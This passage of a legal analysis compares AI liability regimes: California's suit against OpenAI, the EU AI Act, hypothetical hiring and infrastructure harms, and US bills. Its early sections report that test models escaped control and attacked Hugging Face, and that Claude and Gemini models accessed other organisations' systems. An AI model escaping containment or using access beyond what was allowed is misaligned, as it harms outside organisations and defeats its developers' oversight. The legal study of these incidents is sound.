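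Courts can count more violations when the wrong is a misleading statement. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, largely by counting each piece of deceptive marketing as a separate violation. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore cost it far more than the claim that it lost control of its agents.

None of these remedies compensates Hugging Face for the harm the attack did. Hugging Face could sue for negligence itself, but it has worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. A legal nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, and OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

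OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state's suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

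Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic said that a Claude model attacked three organisations during testing, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Pointing to these incidents is a weak legal defence for any one developer, because *The T.J. Hooper* established that a whole industry can be careless. They are a stronger argument for regulating every developer.

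### Does the EU's research exemption cover an escaped model?

The European Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October about the summer's incidents, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the topics of the AI Office's first requests to leading developers included whether they run models in environments the models can't escape.

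It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

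An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission won't police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny, which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but it doesn't fit the text of the Act well. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use, and a company whose model has escaped hasn't supplied it to anyone. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials outside the laboratory.

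The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. If the developer later sells the model, it seems reasonable for this duty to cover what happened while the model was being built. Stanciuc reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument is weaker for a model that never reaches the market, though Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act.

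According to KQED, OpenAI said the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol "and an even more capable pre-release model". The wording suggests that Sol had already been released, and if it was on the EU market by then, the exemption wouldn't obviously cover further tests of it. OpenAI could answer that it was testing an experimental version that it never sold, with the safeguards off. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

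If Scannell is right, a developer could avoid the Act's duties by keeping its most dangerous models for itself. European victims of an escaped model could rarely rely on product liability law either, so most would have to prove carelessness under national law.

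## Can one law handle both kinds of harm?

Legislators wrote most of these laws with something like Case A or Case B in mind, and the escaped test models show how a harm that resembles neither can slip between them. A single statute for all AI harms might close such gaps. Whether it would divide liability coherently depends on what coherence means, and four tests seem reasonable:

- The party able to prevent the harm has a reason to do so.
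- Victims can collect.
- Like cases receive like treatment.
- Firms can tell in advance which role they have.

The tests can conflict. For example, joint and several liability helps victims collect, but it may make a firm that was 10% at fault pay as much as one that was 90% at fault.

### Small losses to millions of people

A third invented case, Case C, is harder to classify than the other two. Suppose 400 vendors build hiring tools on one general-purpose model. The model skips the right-hand column of any two-column CV, so it undercounts those applicants' experience. Over a year, four million people find work a little later than they would have, or in slightly worse jobs, and lose an average of $300 each, or $1.2 billion in total. Some of that money goes to the people who got the jobs instead, so the cost to society is smaller, but the applicants have still lost it.

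The model developer could fix the flaw once for everyone, for perhaps $2 million. Nobody else sees the scale of the problem. The average vendor's tool handled 10,000 of the affected applicants, who lost a total of $3 million, and an employer that screened 100 of them would notice at most a few odd rejections.

The $1.2 billion in losses in Case C exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the catastrophe laws, but that threshold is for property damage. The Future of Life Institute's model bill covers deaths, serious injuries and illnesses, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property. Nobody died in Case C, and wages that people never earned are not property. The infrastructure clause extends to any asset whose disruption would be debilitating for the state's "economic stability", but the hiring tools kept running, and losses of $1.2 billion spread across the country wouldn't debilitate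 any state's economy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines property to include "intangible property". But like SB 53, it covers only help with weapons, loss of control, and unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, so it does not cover misreading CVs.

If the same model had controlled four million heating systems and let the pipes freeze, at a cost of $300 per home, the $1.2 billion would have been property damage, and the developer would have been strictly liable under the institute's bill.

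There is a good reason to leave lost income out of a catastrophe law. If lost income counted, a model with a billion users would reach $1 billion in losses by costing each user a dollar, so strict liability would soon cover ordinary mistakes. But most other laws don't cover Case C either.

### The three cases compared

The table applies Colorado's SB 26-189, the EU's AI Act combined with its revised Product Liability Directive, and the institute's model bill. It assumes all of them are in force, including the AI Act's duties for hiring tools. "No" means these laws give the victims nothing, but older tort or discrimination law may still help them.

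| Case and law | Who is liable? | For what? | Do these laws get the victims paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Colorado | Employer and vendor, by share of fault | $1 million in lost wages | Yes, if both firms can pay |
| A: EU | Employer and vendor, to regulators | Fines for breaching their duties | No |
| A: Model bill | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| B: Colorado | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| B: EU | Model developer, to the Commission; makers of a defective product, to victims | Fines; deaths, injuries and damage to people's own property | A small part |
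| B: Model bill | Model developer | Catastrophic harm, without proof of fault | Probably, up to the developer's assets, though lost sales are uncertain |
| C: Colorado | Nobody, unless the flaw disadvantages a protected group | Nothing, or the lost wages if it does | Usually no |
| C: EU | Vendors, to regulators, if their tools were too inaccurate | Fines | No |
| C: Model bill | Nobody | Nothing | No |

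Colorado's law does reasonably well in Case A, where the employer and the vendor both have something to lose. In Case C, the result depends on who uses two-column CVs. If older applicants use them more often, the flaw may count as age discrimination, and employers and vendors could owe damages. If people of all ages use them equally, the fault rule doesn't apply, though each applicant has lost the same $300. There are good reasons for discrimination law to protect particular groups, but it wasn't designed to deal with faulty software in general.

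Colorado's required notices would help only a little, because they name the vendor as the developer. With 400 tools in use, four million people might never discover that the same model was behind their rejections. The right to correct personal data wouldn't help much either, because Colorado's law excludes "opinions, predictions, scores" from it. An applicant could therefore restore the missing column and still have the bad score, unless the employer agreed to a human review.

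The EU laws give vendors a reason to make their tools accurate, but the Directive doesn't compensate people who have lost only income. The laws also treat similar losses differently, since a homeowner can claim for damage from a burst pipe but an applicant can't claim for the same amount in lost wages.

The model bill works best in Case B, but its penalties are inconsistent. It caps what the state could seek at $5 million per violation if a model helped to kill a thousand people, yet sets no such cap if the model disrupted critical infrastructure and killed nobody.

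Firms also can't always tell which role they have. A company can count its training operations to see whether it has passed the model bill's threshold. But the bill covers only models capable of causing a catastrophe, and a developer may not learn that its model is capable of one until it happens. In Colorado, a model developer's role can depend on whether it knows what its customers are building. Under the AI Act, an employer can become a provider by changing how it uses a tool.

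### One fault rule for everything

The simplest design would make every firm liable for the harm its own carelessness causes, whatever the kind or amount. Nobody would need to decide whether an accident was routine or catastrophic.

But a fault rule that replaced discrimination law would leave the applicants in Case A worse off, because today they can win a disparate-impact claim without proving that anyone was careless. In Case B, a careful developer would owe nothing. In Case C, the fault rule would help only if it also covered purely financial losses, which negligence law usually excludes.

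Reasonable care would also mean very different things for different firms. Wang and colleagues explain that a hiring model has a defined task, so an evaluator can test it on held-back data with known outcomes. Another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its benchmark scores are often a poor guide to its performance in real work. A court would need one standard for the vendor and another for the model developer, which would remove much of the promised simplicity.

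Legislators run into this problem when they try to cover both kinds of AI with one definition. New Mexico's HB 60, for instance, would apply to systems that generate content, but it would also require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind their outputs. Wang and colleagues note that this requirement suits a model trained for one task on an identifiable dataset, but not a general-purpose model. They conclude that rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow, and that governments should regulate uses and impacts instead.

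That argument is persuasive for hiring, where the risk comes from how the model is used. It is weaker for Case B, because every customer gets the model's ability to attack infrastructure, whatever they plan to use the model for.

### A stricter tier above a threshold

A legislature could instead keep ordinary rules for most harm and make developers strictly liable for harm above a threshold. Cases near the threshold would be difficult.

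Suppose a frontier model's bad advice about medicines kills 99 people in a year, and each family's loss is $5 million. Under the model bill, these deaths don't count as a catastrophe, so the families have to prove negligence or a defect under ordinary law. If they have a 40% chance of winning, the developer expects to pay $198 million. If one more person dies, the developer owes $500 million without any proof of fault, which is $302 million more than it expected to pay for 99 deaths.

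Both sides would therefore spend heavily on arguing about whether the hundredth person died from the advice or from an existing illness. The date of each death would matter too, because the bill counts deaths over twelve months. A family that sued after the fortieth death couldn't know which rule would apply to its claim. The hundredth victim might have used a different product from the same developer.

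The Illinois bill has the same edge in reverse, since its protection for developers begins at 100 casualties.

The model bill might accidentally remove its own harm threshold. One clause declares the development of frontier models "an abnormally dangerous activity" under the common law, with no minimum amount of harm, and another preserves common-law claims. The families of the 99 could argue that together these clauses give them a strict liability claim. The Future of Life Institute's summary, however, describes development as ultra-hazardous only when it causes catastrophic harm. A court might still reject the families' argument, because common-law strict liability generally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A legislature that agreed with the summary should write the catastrophic-harm limit into the clause.

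American nuclear law has had a tier like this since 1966. If the regulator declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator has to give up certain defences, including that it wasn't negligent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island didn't qualify, so people who sued over it couldn't rely on the stricter tier.

A better tier would depend on the type of danger. A developer could be strictly liable whenever its model materially helped someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, however many people died. Lawyers would still argue about what counts as material help, but one extra death wouldn't change the rule for everyone else.

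Casualty thresholds cause less trouble in safety duties. The FRONTIER Act uses its threshold to describe a risk that developers must prepare for, so nobody has to count victims afterwards to decide whether a developer should have prepared.

### Separate laws

A state could adopt both Colorado's fault rule for discrimination and the institute's model bill for catastrophes without much conflict, because each leaves other claims in place and neither requires anything the other forbids. A vendor could consult only the discrimination statute and a model developer only the catastrophe statute, but a company in both roles would need to consult each statute.

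The Future of Life Institute proposes two laws. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) promotes the other one, a product-liability bill. If a state passed both bills, the families of 99 victims would have to prove a defect but not carelessness, and the families of 100 would have to prove neither. The 100-victim threshold would remain, but it would matter less.

Some members of Congress have also treated the two subjects separately. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

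Separate laws seem the best of the three designs, because Cases A and B call for different defendants and different proof. Legislators could reduce the confusion by using the same names for the same companies in both. They would still need a way to handle Case C, which neither law would cover.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025 to cover nearly all AI harms with one product-liability law. The bill treats AI systems as products and defines harm to include financial and reputational injury as well as physical injury, property damage and serious emotional distress.

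A claimant could win by proving any one of the following:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- The developer gave careless instructions or warnings.
- The system didn't live up to an express warranty.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

If the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. The bill also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer would have trouble arguing that an unplanned dangerous ability was not part of the design.

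A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case at its request, as long as the developer was in court and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or could not be brought into court, the deployer could owe whatever the developer would have owed. Many states have similar rules for shops that sell defective goods.

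In Case A, the applicants could claim their lost wages from the vendor. They would have to prove a defect, carelessness or a broken warranty, which may be harder than showing unequal pass rates. An employer that had used the tool as intended could usually leave the lawsuit, so this bill alone would give it little reason to check the results for bias, although it would still have a reason under existing discrimination law.

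In Case B, the attacker counts as a deployer because the definition includes people who use AI for personal purposes. The model developer could also be liable, since attackers' misuse of a powerful model is foreseeable, but victims would still have to prove that the model was defective or that the developer was careless.

The larger obstacle is that only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general can sue. The power company and the businesses that lost sales suffered almost all of the $2 billion loss, but they apparently couldn't bring a claim, even though the headings of the liability sections mention harm to a "business or consumer".

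The bill would help most in Case C. Lost income is a financial injury, the applicants could sue as a class, and the bill bans contract terms that waive their rights. They could also point to an obvious safer design, a model that reads both columns. But a court might doubt that misreading a CV is "unreasonably dangerous", and the applicants would then have to prove carelessness. It might also refuse to hear four million claims together if each applicant had to prove they would have got a particular job.

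The bill is unclear about how to divide damages. If the developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which mixes joint and several liability with proportionate liability. If the employer in Case A had misused the tool and been 60% at fault, and the vendor was bankrupt, the employer might owe either its $600,000 share or the full $1 million.

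The rule for bankrupt developers also works badly for catastrophes. If the damage in Case B bankrupted the model developer, the small firm could have to pay for it. The firm can raise only $5 million, and its right to recover the money from the developer would be worth very little.

In June 2026, wtfvote.us still listed the AI LEAD Act's latest action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

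### Would federal law override the states' rules?

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could keep stronger protections. Colorado's fault rule should mostly remain in force, because it divides damages under the state's own discrimination law and the bill would create a separate federal claim. Colorado protects a developer when an employer uses its tool in an unintended way, but the federal bill could hold the developer liable for some foreseeable misuse. Applicants could choose whichever claim suited them.

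The FRONTIER Act would go further by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in certain areas, including incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, and could regulate deployers through civil rights and consumer protection law. Ordinary negligence claims over Case B and discrimination claims over Case A should therefore survive. Colorado's fault rule probably would too, though a vendor that trained its own model might challenge the duty to document that model.

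The institute's model bill is more vulnerable because it applies only to frontier developers. Its supporters could argue that strict liability makes developers pay for harm without telling them how to build a model, and so isn't a "substantive obligation". Courts might disagree. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that state tort duties counted as "requirements", and that a federal medical device law overrode them. A court would also have to decide whether liability for a catastrophe falls within one of the FRONTIER Act's subject areas.

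The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. It would override certain state AI rules but allow states to give more protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A September Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also override state AI laws, but whether that included Colorado's fault rule could depend on whether courts saw the rule as AI law or as part of discrimination law.

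### Harms that nobody can sue over

The applicants in Case C could at least put a number on their loss. Other AI harms affect society so broadly that it's hard to say who the claimant would be. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) offers an indirect way to look for such harms, by checking which risks companies tell their investors about.

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed reports both before and after, they checked whether its filings mentioned that type of risk.

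The filings disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of social system harms. These social harms include disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable news, and concentration of power. For discrimination and privacy, the figure was somewhat under half.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because harms to the public rarely give any individual a legal claim. A person who suffers discrimination can sue, which may eventually cost shareholders money, but nobody can easily sue over a decline in public debate. Companies disclose few types of risk in general, but that doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance, compared with 1% in the real data.

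The study counts disclosures rather than lawsuits or damages, so it does not measure liability. An undisclosed harm may or may not have cost the company anything. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the researchers link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

One result also suggests that lawsuits aren't the full explanation. Before 2024, filings missed 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped social groups, but since then they have missed only 3%. The right to sue over such harms hardly changed that much in so short a time. The researchers think ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may have prompted companies to disclose many kinds of AI risk at once. The filings still included almost no social system harms.

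The social category includes some harms with identifiable victims. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Those outlets can estimate their losses. Their main obstacle, like that of the applicants in Case C, is the lack of a law covering purely financial losses, which a legislature could pass.

It couldn't do the same for a population that has become slightly worse informed, because no court could work out what each person had lost. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to hold companies to account for harms like these, for instance by fining them. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI is a related approach, since the state doesn't have to find an individual who can prove a loss.
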